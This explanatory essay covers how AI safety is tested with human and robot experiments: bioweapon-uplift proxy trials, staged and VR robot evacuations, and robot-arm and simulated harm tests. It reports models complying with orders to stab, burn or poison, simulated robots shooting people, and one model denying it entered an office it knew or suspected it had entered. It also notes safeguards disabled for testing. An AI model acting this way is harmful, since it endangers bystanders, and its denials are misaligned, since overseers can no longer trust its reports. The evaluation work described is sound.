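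Some evidence also suggests that hands-on work is still harder for AI to assist. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that AI was helping scientists less in the laboratory than elsewhere. But scientists already know how to handle their equipment, so AI may help novices more.

The Active Site result is still a valid measurement of what novices could do with mid-2025 models in eight weeks. It is a poor basis for claims about the models of December 2026, and probably underestimates what novices could do with them. Hong and colleagues caution against using it as a worst-case estimate.

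### When the omitted steps are the hard ones

A proxy covers only part of the dangerous activity, so the benefit of AI over the whole depends on steps that nobody tested. Write $R$ for the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. Then

$$R_{\text{whole}} = R_{\text{tested}} \times R_{\text{omitted}}$$

where $R_{\text{omitted}}$ compares the people in each group who got through the tested part. If AI multiplies success on the tested steps by 1.4 and makes no difference to the rest, the ratio for the whole is 1.4. If it also triples success on the omitted steps, the ratio is 4.2. AI may well be more useful for planning and paperwork than for handling equipment, in which case a laboratory test would understate its overall effect.

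A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean a high risk. If 5% of people complete the tested steps and only one in a hundred of those could manage the rest, one person in 2,000 would complete the whole activity. A team that reported only the 5% would overstate the risk a hundredfold.

The usual defense, that the team kept the hardest steps and the others hardly matter, depends on the team knowing which steps are hardest. When planning their trial, Hong and colleagues expected the task that Rodriguez and colleagues later examined to be the easiest of the three core tasks. They assumed that 58.5% of the group without AI would succeed at it, but only 18% did. If careful designers can be that wrong about steps they included and piloted, their guesses about the steps they left out deserve little confidence.

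### When nobody has a reason to refuse

Someone asked to build a birdhouse has no moral reason to stop. If she were using the same skills to build something that would hurt people, she might refuse, ask questions or call the police. A team that uses a harmless task therefore learns whether people can do the work, but very little about whether they would agree to do it for a harmful goal.

A harmless proxy task would also never trigger the safeguards that make a model refuse a dangerous one. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the safety classifiers, which are filters meant to block dangerous conversations, were switched off. This was sensible for measuring what the models could do, but the trial could not show how often a normal product would have refused. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that versions of the model with full production safeguards refused every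 request on one dangerous task.

In the terms used earlier, a proxy study estimates $P(\text{success} \mid \text{followed})$ and assumes that the probability of the model giving a harmful instruction and the probability of someone following it are both close to 1. That is reasonable for a willing attacker who has found a model that will help. The same assumption greatly overstates the risk from an ordinary user of a well-protected product, or from a plan that depends on persuading strangers to take part.

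Some newer tests use harmless tasks and no human participants. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which GPT-6.2 Astra carried out simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms by itself. Such a test avoids the need to recruit novices, but it shows only what the model could do if every instruction were carried out exactly, not whether a nervous beginner would understand the instructions.

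### When volunteers differ from attackers

People who volunteer for a study may be more or less capable than people who intend harm. Half of the Active Site participants came from biological fields, though they had little laboratory experience. They also had a safe, well-equipped place to work. But they signed up for eight weeks of paid work, while someone obsessed with causing harm might keep going for years.

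In Hong and colleagues' trial, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as not finishing. Among those who kept attending, 79.7% succeeded at cell culture with AI and 62.5% without it. Both rates were higher than in the full sample, but the ratio between them was nearly the same, at 1.28 compared with 1.25. On this task, at least, motivation affected how many people succeeded much more than how much the AI helped them. A trial may therefore estimate the ratio better than the number of attackers who would succeed.

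Romero-Severson and colleagues consider paying volunteers enough to make them as determined as an attacker, but note that pay can attract people who care mainly about the money. Even within the limits that review boards set, a bonus is a different motive from hatred or ideology, and may encourage people to work quickly rather than carefully.

As a rule of thumb, they also suggest that the number of people in the AI group should be at least one divided by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure. If that probability is 1%, the group should have at least 100 people, so that the team can detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. This rule allows studies that are too small. With 100 participants and a true success rate of 1%, there is a 37% chance that nobody succeeds. By the rule of three, the team would need about 300 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least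 one success.

### The case for proxies and how to validate them

A defender of proxies can accept all of this and still argue that a harmless task requiring the relevant skills is the best evidence available. No review board should let novices attempt the real thing, and the alternatives, written questions and expert forecasts, have predicted laboratory performance badly. According to METR's commentary, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet participants in the Active Site trial who had access to o3 had a completion rate no better than that of people without AI. Expert forecasts were also wrong. Researchers could discover this only by putting people in a laboratory, which they could not have done without a harmless task.

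Proxy studies are worth running because a flawed measurement can be better than a confident guess. But a proxy can be the best evidence available and still be inaccurate. Researchers need to show that people who do well on the proxy would also do well on the dangerous task, and that AI would help them to a similar degree on both. The second condition is easy to overlook. For example, a driving simulator might rank drivers correctly but exaggerate how much a navigation aid helps them.

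Most of the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues thought that success in the Active Site tasks would correlate strongly with the ability to complete a full virus-building procedure, which gives some support to using the tasks as a proxy. They saw a weaker link with actual harm. If a future trial found that AI raised completion from 5% to 25%, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. These are informed opinions, and many of the same forecasters had misjudged the results of the Active Site tasks.

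Some direct checks are possible without doing anything dangerous. The simplest is to have experienced people attempt the proxy. If they can't do it, the task or its materials are at fault. At Los Alamos, a technician completed the task before any volunteer tried it. Hong and colleagues lowered the success threshold for one task after the trial because the original was too strict for the materials supplied. They did this before they knew which group each participant was in, and set the new threshold to match what their own staff could achieve. Experts should also do much better than novices; otherwise the proxy probably measures luck or patience.

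A stronger check would use a harmless activity that researchers can test in both a short and a complete form, such as restoring an old bicycle. In the short version, a novice gets the correct parts and a fitted workshop. In the complete version, she has to identify and buy the parts, find tools and somewhere to work, and then restore the bicycle to a rideable condition. Researchers could randomly assign people to one version or the other, with or without AI, and compare the benefit of AI in the two. If the benefit were 1.4 in the short version and 4 in the complete one, this would show that leaving out shopping and setup can hide most of the effect. The exact correction would not carry over from bicycles to viruses, but repeating the comparison across several kinds of work would show how large the error tends to be.

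Any such check would become outdated as models improve, because a new model may be better at the steps the short version leaves out. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose running a few large human studies to find where AI makes a difference, then turning those points into benchmarks that researchers can give to every new model. This would be much faster than running another human study each time. But the benchmarks would also miss anything the original studies omitted, so researchers would need to check them against new human studies from time to time.

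## Simulated danger and robots in place of people

A harmless task can show whether an AI can guide someone, but it gives nobody a reason to disobey. To find out whether people will follow a machine into danger, researchers have to make them feel endangered while keeping them safe. They have tried this with smoke machines and virtual reality. Other researchers avoid the problem by having the AI control a robot, so the test needs no participant.

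### The staged fire at Georgia Tech

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the best-known staged emergency, which took place at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The volunteers, most of them college students, did not know the study's true purpose. A brightly colored robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led them to a conference room, where they filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

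While a volunteer was behind the closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When she opened the door, she saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red lights and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway she had entered through. Paul Robinette, who ran the study for his doctorate, had expected people to ignore a robot that had already got lost, but they followed it.

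Accounts differ on the number of participants. The conference paper by Robinette and his colleagues reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot. Ubergizmo (2016), a gadget news site, gives a total of 30, of whom 26 followed, two stayed in the room and two were not counted for unrelated reasons. The institute's figure of 42 volunteers apparently includes some smaller trials of other malfunctions. If the two who stayed count as not following, the rate is 26 out of 28, or 93% (95% confidence interval roughly 76% to 99%).

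Following the robot may have been reasonable, since it pointed to an exit and the hallway back to the entrance was full of smoke. Better evidence of misplaced trust comes from trials in which the robot also made obvious errors during the emergency. People questioned the robot in those trials, but some still followed when it sent them toward a dark room blocked by furniture.

A hidden researcher drove the robot, so no AI chose the route. Such a study is easier to approve because a review board can judge a fixed route in advance. However, the experiment measured only whether people followed the robot, not how often an AI would choose the wrong exit.

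It is also unclear whom the volunteers trusted. *Overtrust in the Robotic Age* (Wagner, Borenstein and Howard, 2018) suggests that people may credit a robot with knowledge it doesn't have. Most participants gave such reasons afterwards, saying that the robot knew more than they did or that nobody would program it to lead people astray. The second reason reflects trust in the people behind the robot. A volunteer on a campus has good grounds for that trust, but someone who takes a job from an unknown agent on RentAHuman does not.

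The researchers suspect that time pressure led people to see the robot as an authority figure, a little like the experimenter in Stanley Milgram's obedience studies. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had stopped trusting a robot that made mistakes. Seeing a mistake did not put people on their guard once there was smoke in the hallway, so anyone relying on the calmer tests would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

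### Why such staging is rare

Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) explain in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* why emergencies are hard to study in experiments. The fight-or-flight response strongly affects how people decide in an emergency, but it starts only when they believe they may be in danger. Participants who believe this may panic and hurt themselves. But because participants know they are in an experiment, they are likely not to believe it, and then the data are of doubtful value.

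Holbrook, Holman and colleagues wrote in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (2023) that it is hard to stage an emergency that convinces people, satisfies a review board and doesn't accidentally endanger anyone, and that this "deters progress in this area." Members of the group had relevant experience from working on the Georgia Tech fire study and another real-world evacuation study published in 2020. But the paper also presents their own virtual-reality system as the alternative, and it gives no count of plans that boards have rejected.

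Precautions can also warn participants about the simulated danger. For example, a team using smoke should exclude people with asthma, but a question about asthma on the sign-up form hints at the smoke. The team could include it among twenty other health questions, which would help a little.

### The fire and the shooting in virtual reality

In virtual reality (VR), a person wears a headset that shows a computer-generated scene she can move through. Researchers can use VR to stage a disaster that no ethics board would allow in a real building, and repeat it exactly for each participant.

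A team led by the University of California, Merced, published such a study in *Computers in Human Behavior* in late 2026. According to the Korean news report *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026), about 300 students experienced a simulated fire or shooting. The virtual laboratory copied the real one down to a red stapler on the desk. In the fire, a device around the student's neck gave off a smell of smoke while a heater blew warm air. In the shooting, students heard screams and breaking glass that the researchers had recorded themselves.

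The guide robot lost its way twice and told the student so. It then announced an emergency and asked the student to follow. Fifty-nine percent of students followed it past a safe exit or hiding place toward the flames or gunfire. Sixty-nine percent followed a humanoid robot, compared with 49% for one that did not look human, and students who already liked robots were more likely to follow. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* gives the same overall result, nearly three in five.

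The 20-point gap between the robots is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If a third of the students met each robot and the rest were in a comparison group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7 to 33 points. The gap also may not hold in calmer settings. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) reports that people grow more suspicious of a humanoid that makes errors, especially when it is an expressive conversation partner. A humanoid appearance could therefore make people warier of a robot in conversation but still more likely to follow it in a fire.

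Holbrook and colleagues described in 2023 how they planned to make the scene believable, though the final study may differ in some details. A physical robot greeted each student, who then put on the headset and saw a copy of the same room, with the robot in the same place. The student toured a peaceful building for about five minutes. The robot encouraged her to wander off, explained that she could leave by any visible exit, and had her choose the way out. The researchers wanted to rule out the objection that people follow a robot in VR only because they think the program requires it.

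The consent process was franker than at Georgia Tech. Research assistants told students that the program would select events that could happen on a campus, potentially including life-threatening emergencies. The students therefore consented to a limited class of events, similar to the list of permitted actions in the kitchen study. The warning presumably made them somewhat warier, but the quiet first building then gave them time to relax.

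In VR, participants can't be burned or trampled, but they can still be distressed. A student who has lived through a school shooting could be badly upset by a virtual one, and a review board has to count that as a risk. Participants can stop by taking off the headset, which is much simpler than stopping a real task while holding a pan of hot oil. But if the most frightened people leave, those who remain will be calmer than the public, so researchers should report how many people stopped early.

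### What the shutdown condition shows

Students in a headset might treat the simulated emergency as a game. The researchers address this concern mainly with a condition in which the robot shuts down when the emergency begins. In the 2023 design, a separate group had a robot that said "There is an emergency, I will power down" and then shut down. In the published study, every student whose robot shut down fled or hid immediately.

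This result rules out the explanations that the exits were hard to see or that students wandered toward the flames out of curiosity. The students evidently understood that they needed to escape, and they could find somewhere safe without help. If the team assigned students to the conditions at random, the robot's guidance must have caused the difference, since 59% of students went toward the danger with it and nobody did without it.

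But the shutdown condition can't show that the students were afraid, or that they would have done the same with their lives at stake. People also take cover when someone shoots at them in a video game. Each condition also gave students an obvious next move. A student who hears that there is an emergency and that her guide is switching off will look for a way out, and a student in a study about guide robots may follow the robot because that seems to be the point. The free exploration beforehand makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The shutdown condition also can't distinguish trust in the robot from confidence that nothing in a headset can hurt them.

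Measuring physical reactions would help settle the first point. The 2023 design included measurements of pupil size and grip strength, which change with stress. These measures are imperfect too, because a horror film can quicken viewers' pulses without making them flee. Researchers could also give students a stake by paying them a bonus that they lose if the fire reaches them, although losing $10 is a weak substitute for being burned.

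Holbrook and colleagues also planned to use a full-body suit that stimulates nerves and muscles electrically through 90 channels, so that a simulated injury would cause real pain. 홍's account of the published study mentions smell and heat but no suit. The suit would give people a reason to avoid the flames, but it would bring back some of the harm that VR was supposed to remove. The review board would have to decide how much pain was acceptable, and the students would know beforehand that the pain had an approved limit.

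A further comparison could test whether the robot itself matters by showing some students a lit arrow pointing the wrong way, or playing them a recorded human voice giving the same directions. If 59% followed the arrow too, the result would show how people respond to guidance in an emergency, but little about AI.

### The same evacuation in a real building

The best evidence that behavior in VR resembles behavior outside it comes from *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their plan before they collected data. They recreated an evacuation experiment in VR that had already been run in a real building. In both versions, participants followed a robot to a location and read an article until a fire alarm sounded. The robot then tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit, although they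 knew of nearer ones.

People's choice of exit, the time they took and their trust in the robot were all closely similar in the two settings. This similarity is more reassuring if there were many participants. If 80% of 30 people followed the robot in each setting, for instance, the true rates could still differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction.

Even if people behaved identically in a headset and in a real hallway, the match would only show how they respond to a fire alarm. People often stay in a building when an alarm sounds, as the Georgia Tech Research Institute notes, and most alarms that office workers and students hear are drills or faults. Someone who hears one during an experiment is therefore probably not frightened in either setting. If her beliefs about the danger are nearly the same in both, similar behavior is unsurprising.

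In a severe emergency, those beliefs would differ, because only the person in the physical building would know that she could die. The matching results for the alarm show that people can find their way in VR and that they treat a virtual robot much like a physical one. But people felt little fear in either version, so the results can't show how fear would affect their behavior.

It isn't clear whether VR understates or overstates how readily people follow a robot in a real emergency. Fear might make people cling to any confident guide, in which case the 59% is too low. The contrast between the smoke-filled hallway and the earlier calm simulations suggests this. But following a robot toward virtual flames carries no physical risk, and real heat on the face might send people running for the nearest door.

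Researchers can't compare how people behave in VR and in person during a shooting, because they would have to make people believe a real one was happening. They could instead compare the two settings at several levels of danger that an ethics board would accept in both, such as an alarm, an alarm with a smell of smoke, and an alarm with visible smoke. If people behaved alike at every level, it would be more reasonable to extend the VR results to worse dangers. If the difference grew as the apparent danger increased, the VR shooting would be a poor guide to what people would do in a real one.

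### Robots that carry out the instruction

A robot arm can handle a knife or a hot burner without putting a participant at risk, so testers can use more dangerous tasks. In September 2026, the evaluation group Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test of whether AI models controlling a real robot refuse unsafe instructions. 爱范儿's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes how three models controlled a two-armed tabletop robot. Testers told them to stab a baby doll, put a can of compressed air on a burner, push a screwdriver into a toaster, drop a power bank into a pot of water, and mix two household chemicals that give off a toxic gas. They gave each model each instruction 20 times.

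*AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in the 300 trials, 20 of them by one model on one task. Going by 爱范儿's figures, that model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which refused 20% of its trials, attempted the other 80% and completed 34%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused 2%, attempted 97% and completed about 60%. It tried to stab the doll in 19 of 20 trials and succeeded in 17. MolmoAct2, an open model built specifically for robots, refused no trials but completed only 6%.

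Counting only completed harms would therefore rank MolmoAct2 as the safest of the three, when it was only the least skilled. Safety that comes from lack of skill disappears as models improve. In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored several models on ordinary robot tasks such as stacking bowls, and GPT-6 Astra beat the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol by 33 percentage points.

A refusal rate measures propensity, but it does not show why a model complied. Leong (2026) writes in *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* that leading models "prefer to execute dangerous physical tasks" up to 97% of the time. "Prefer" is too strong, because a model could have complied without identifying the object it was handling. The instruction for the doll was to stab "the thing that's not the bread", and the one for the power bank called it a "black brick". The danger to someone standing next to the burner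 is the same either way, but the reason matters a great deal to a developer, because a model that misses a hazard needs a different remedy from one that recognises it and carries on.

Leet and colleagues, who also work with Robocurve, gave six models four of the same instructions, leaving out the one about chemicals, and ran 20 trials of each instruction with each model. GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to stab the doll in most trials. No model refused any other task more than once in 20 trials, even though an exploding can or a battery fire could injure anyone in the room. Testing with only the doll would make these models look safer than they are, and the accidents an AI is likely to cause in a kitchen are much more like the can on the burner.

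The results for the doll also conflict. Astra tried to stab it in nearly every RoboHarm trial but refused in most of Leet and colleagues' trials, on the same type of robot. With 20 trials in each test, the difference is far too large to be chance. Leet and colleagues don't explain it. A change to the model, its prompt or its tools could be responsible, so a refusal rate seems to reflect the particular setup as much as the model. Leet and colleagues' framework gives language models a tool for ending a trial with a stated reason. MolmoAct2 can only output movements, so it can't use this tool, which may be why it never refused.

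Robots also need protection during tests. Leet and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which unsafe actions by Astra damaged the hardware and eventually halted the tests. Their framework passes each action through "guards", software that can reduce a movement to the robot's operating limits or abort the trial. Testers can allow the unsafe behavior they are studying and block other unsafe behavior.

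These tests also take little time. Leet and colleagues set up their safety test with an initial model in under two days, and each further model took three to eight hours. Robot tests can therefore keep pace with new model releases, unlike the Active Site trial.

Simulation allows even harsher scenes. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, put models in control of a simulated armed robot whose only job was to deliver a package. GPT-5.6 shot a protester blocking the entrance in 21 of 30 runs. In 20 of 30 runs of another scene, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a warehouse worker. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. Even so, by the rule of three, zero shootings in 30 runs of a scene is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The objection to the students in headsets also applies here, since a model may behave differently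 if it takes the scene for a game.

### What disappears with the person

In a robot test, the tester learns about the model's propensity from what it attempts and about its competence from what it completes, but cannot measure human compliance.

In RoboHarm a person gives the order and the AI carries it out, whereas in an AI-directed test the AI gives the order. A model that refuses to put a can on a burner itself might still tell someone else to do it, or the reverse, so even RoboHarm's measurement of propensity may not apply to AI-directed tests.

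Leaving out the person can make the AI look more dangerous than it would be in use, since hardly any adult would hand a toddler a knife because a voice assistant suggested it. It can also hide danger, because people can handle objects better than robots can. Suppose Astra told people to do these tasks as often as it attempted them itself, and anyone who agreed could do them easily. Replacing the robot with a person would then reduce the number of harmful tasks completed only if fewer than about 64% of people agreed. Most people would refuse to stab something that looked like a baby, but many might put an unfamiliar can where they were told.

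People can also correct the AI's perception. Someone guided by a camera assistant can say that the pitcher is hot or that the cord is caught, and the next instruction may improve. A robot test leaves out both this help and the confusion that people introduce, which greatly worsened the results in Bean and colleagues' medical study.

### When a model passes in text and fails in a room

The cheapest test describes a situation in words and asks the model what it would do. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) compared this method with tests in which the model acts, in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, work for Anthropic's fellowship program published in December. They put five current Claude models through six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot.

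The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text-only tests, but when they controlled the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures and warn that the figures are not real-world rates. They conclude that text-only tests can substantially overestimate how safe a model will be when it controls a robot.

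One reason is that a written scenario does part of the model's work. A sentence that mentions a toddler and a knife has already picked out the two things that matter in the room. A model looking through a camera has to find them among everything else. In symbols,

$$P(\text{safe}) = P(\text{notices})\,P(\text{safe} \mid \text{notices}) + P(\text{misses})\,P(\text{safe} \mid \text{misses})$$

and a text test mostly measures $P(\text{safe} \mid \text{notices})$. Suppose a model acts safely 99% of the time when it has noticed a hazard and half the time when it hasn't, and that it notices 70% of hazards. The written test would find unsafe behavior in 1% of cases, while the true figure would be about 16%. Jindal and colleagues' injury scenarios showed the same weakness, with models much worse at recognizing risks on video than in writing.

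The denials about the office are harder to explain this way, because Fable 5.1 at least suspected what it had done. The model was apparently less honest when carrying out a task itself than when responding to a written hypothetical.

The gap also appears in tests without robots. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* reports on Anthropic's tests of an earlier model operating a computer through its graphical interface. Some kinds of misuse, including help with a chemical weapon, occurred in those tests but were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training was probably less effective in that setting.

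An assistant that watches a person through a phone camera has the same perception problem as the simulated robot, so a good score on written safety questions is weak evidence of what it will tell the person to do. Testers could combine the methods by showing a model camera footage of a ceiling lamp, recording its instructions, and then playing the dangerous ones to people working on a virtual lamp in a headset. This would estimate how often the model gives dangerous instructions and how often people follow them without exposing anyone to a live wire, although the participants would know that the virtual wire couldn't hurt them.

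## Deception, confederates and debriefing

Researchers could hang a real lamp, tell a participant that the circuit is live and secretly leave it dead. She would be safe, and because she would think the wire could hurt her, she would decide whether to follow the AI much as she would at home. But she would have consented to the study based on a partly false description of it.

### What the rules allow

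The Common Rule offers two ways to approve such a study. One is the exemption for benign behavioral interventions, which covers deception only if participants agree beforehand to be "unaware of or misled regarding the nature or purposes of the research" (US Department of Health and Human Services, *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018). Researchers can meet this condition by stating in the consent form that they will explain the full purpose only at the end.

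The SACHRP committee's advice to HHS (2017) makes this exemption hard to use for AI-directed tests. Physical tasks qualify only if they are minor, incidental to the study and add no risk, such as walking while listening to music. Making a sandwich might qualify, but assembling a wardrobe probably wouldn't. The committee also considered a study in which students use a simulated dating app and a member of the research team rejects them. Although the students have agreed that the researchers will withhold some of the goals and methods, the study is not exempt because many students will probably feel ashamed or humiliated. A test in which an AI convinces a participant that she has hurt a stranger would be ineligible for the same reason.

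The other way is for an IRB to approve a consent process that omits or changes some of the usual information. Under section 46.116(f), the board must find that:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The researchers could not practicably do it without the change.
- If they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do the research without it.
- The change will not harm participants' rights or welfare.
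- Participants will get the missing information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

The FDA applies matching conditions to minimal-risk clinical investigations, which could include a test of AI-guided first aid.

A board that alters the consent requirements may not change those in paragraph (a) of the section, which entitles people to the information a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. Oddly, the same five conditions allow the board to waive consent entirely, including paragraph (a).

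Psychologists in the United States also follow the American Psychological Association's ethics code (APA, 2017). Standard 8.07 permits deception only if the study's value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. It forbids deceiving people about research that psychologists can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Standard 8.08 covers debriefing, or telling participants afterwards what was really going on and repairing any distress or false belief. Most engineers at AI companies are not psychologists, so the code binds them only if their employer or review board adopts it.

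A typical board would probably apply these rules to four possible tests as follows.

| AI-directed test | Exemption, with agreement to be misled | Altered consent under 46.116(f) | APA standard 8.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant makes a sandwich, unaware that the team is measuring obedience | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Participant works on a dead wire that she believes is live | Not allowed | Possible, if the board expects only a mild fright | Possible, on the same condition |
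| AI tells participant to give a confederate what she believes are severe shocks | Not allowed | Very unlikely | Not allowed |
| Participant works on a live wire that she believes is dead | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Researchers may sometimes make a safe task look dangerous, but not the reverse. The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) limits deception to minimal-risk studies and says researchers should not deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part. This is best read as a ban on hiding reasons to refuse. Read literally, it could rule out even the dead wire, since some people would be more willing if they knew it was dead. The University of Maine's *Deception & Incomplete Disclosure in Human Subjects Research Guidance* is a little more flexible, saying that the board may choose not to approve deception in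 riskier studies.

The APA's draft revision of its code, *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), would bar deception whenever pain or severe distress is "reasonably foreseeable". This covers more cases than the current wording, "reasonably expected", especially when a model is improvising, because researchers can foresee many instructions that they don't expect. The draft drew more than 2,650 comments, according to the Society of Addiction Psychology (2025), and APA's *Ethics Committee Presents* shows that the task force was still presenting a draft at the association's August 2026 convention.

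### A confederate who seems to suffer

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, ran the best-known experiments of this kind. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), he reported that an experimenter told 40 men to give another man an electric shock for each mistake in a memory test. The shocks appeared to rise in 15-volt steps from 15 to 450 volts. The other man was a confederate and received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and soon after he stopped answering. None of the 40 men quit before 300 volts, and 26 (65%) continued to 450 volts.

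In a later variation of Milgram's experiment, the confederate mentioned a heart condition and, at 150 volts, demanded to be let out. Again, 26 of 40 men (65%) went to 450 volts. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* reports the same rate for the best-known variation, in which the protests were tape-recorded. But *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, a 2025 study that still uses Milgram's method, points out that a clear majority obeyed in only some of his many conditions.

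A modern team could replace the experimenter with a voice assistant. The test would still measure compliance, as long as the participant believed the victim was real. It would measure propensity only if a real model chose the orders, because a fixed script doesn't show what a model would say. It would measure almost nothing about competence, because anyone can press a switch.

Such a test would also repeat the harm that made Milgram notorious. He described men who sweated, trembled and stuttered, and three who had uncontrollable seizures. *Meta-Milgram* notes that participants gave verbal consent without knowing what they were agreeing to, and signed a waiver releasing Yale from legal responsibility. The Common Rule now prohibits such waivers.

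Tuning a test to produce obedience is also a scientific problem. *Manufacturing Pessimism* draws on historical research suggesting that Milgram kept adjusting the procedure to get high rates of compliance. The experimenter also departed from his script and prodded one woman 26 times. A team that tries ten AI personas should publish the results for all ten, because the result for the one people obeyed most is real but extreme.

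### Stopping at 150 volts

Jerry Burger, a psychologist at Santa Clara University, repeated part of Milgram's study but ended each session at 150 volts, after participants had heard the victim demand to be released and had decided whether to go on. In Milgram's heart-condition variation, 33 of the 40 men continued after that demand, and 26 of those 33 (79%) continued to the highest voltage, so the decision at 150 volts largely predicted how far a man would go. Stopping there spared Burger's participants the worst part, in which the victim screams and then falls silent.

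In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), Burger reported that 28 of 40 people (70%) were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version. Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times* calls the new rate "only slightly lower". But with 40 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the change ranges from a fall of about 31 percentage points to a rise of about 6, which is too wide to establish that the rate fell only slightly.

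Burger added other safeguards, quoted in Econlib (2017). He screened volunteers in two steps to exclude people who might react badly. He told them repeatedly that they could leave and keep their $50, gave them a sample shock of only 15 volts, and debriefed them within seconds of the session ending. These precautions may have changed the result, because people who passed the screening may be calmer than the public, and the guaranteed payment made it easier to leave.

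The weakness of stopping at 150 volts is that behavior beyond that point has to be extrapolated. If the old 79% still held, about $0.70 \times 0.79 = 55\%$ of Burger's participants would have gone to the end. But that 79% comes from 33 men in the early 1960s, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 91%, and nobody knows whether it applies to the carefully screened men and women Burger tested in 2006. The turning point also depends on the script. In the 1963 version, the victim made no protest at 150 volts, and stopping there would have shown 100% obedience.

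AI-directed tests have no equivalent of Milgram's full sessions, which showed how many participants continued past a given point. A team could stop a kitchen test when the participant reaches for a pan of hot oil, but it would have to guess how many participants would have poured the oil. Stopping early is still a good safeguard, provided the team reports how many people reached for the pan and doesn't count them as having poured the oil.

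A second confederate can also change the outcome. In another of Burger's conditions, participants first watched someone refuse to go on, and 19 of 30 (63%) continued anyway. But in one of Milgram's variations, two confederates refused, and only 4 of 40 participants went to the end. A participant alone with an AI has nobody to copy, so her compliance may be a poor guide to what she would do with two skeptical friends present.

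### A victim that everyone knows is fake

In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (2006), Mel Slater and colleagues removed the deception. The 34 participants knew that the woman they were shocking was computer-generated and that the shocks weren't real. Of the 23 who could see and hear her, 17 gave all 20 shocks and six stopped early. The other 11 communicated with her only by text, and every one of them gave all 20. With so few people, chance could explain that difference, but heart rate and skin conductance measurements also showed more stress in those who could see and hear her.

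Some participants stopped even though they knew the victim was virtual, so a virtual victim can evidently provoke some of the relevant feelings without deception. A review board would find such a study much easier to approve. But the completion rate of 74% can't measure willingness to hurt people, because everyone knew that they weren't hurting anyone. The method is better for comparisons, such as whether people stop sooner when an AI refuses to explain its orders.

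*Shock Treatment* describes an unusual alternative in which researchers rebuilt Milgram's laboratory and put 14 professional actors through his procedure. A director helped each actor develop a character beforehand, but the actors did not know what would happen. All 14 went beyond 150 volts, and the conditions that produced higher shocks in Milgram's studies tended to do so here. Actors can consent to surprises as part of their job, but their behavior is partly an educated guess about what a character would do, and some had surely heard of Milgram.

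### Orders by telephone

*An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966) is the closest precedent for an AI-directed test. Charles Hofling and colleagues had a "Dr. Smith," whom the nurses didn't know, telephone 22 nurses on hospital wards, one at a time, and tell each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, and hospital policy forbade giving drugs on a telephone order alone. Twenty-one of the nurses were ready to give the dose. The capsules contained only sugar, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before she reached the patient.

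The sugar and the observer each protected the patients, so if one safeguard had failed, the other would still have prevented harm. The nurses didn't know they were in a study, so the design also avoided the suspicion that is a problem in laboratory studies. When Hofling and colleagues described the situation to other nurses, 10 of 12 said they would refuse, as did all 21 student nurses. Predictions based on a questionnaire would therefore have been badly wrong about how nurses behaved on the wards.

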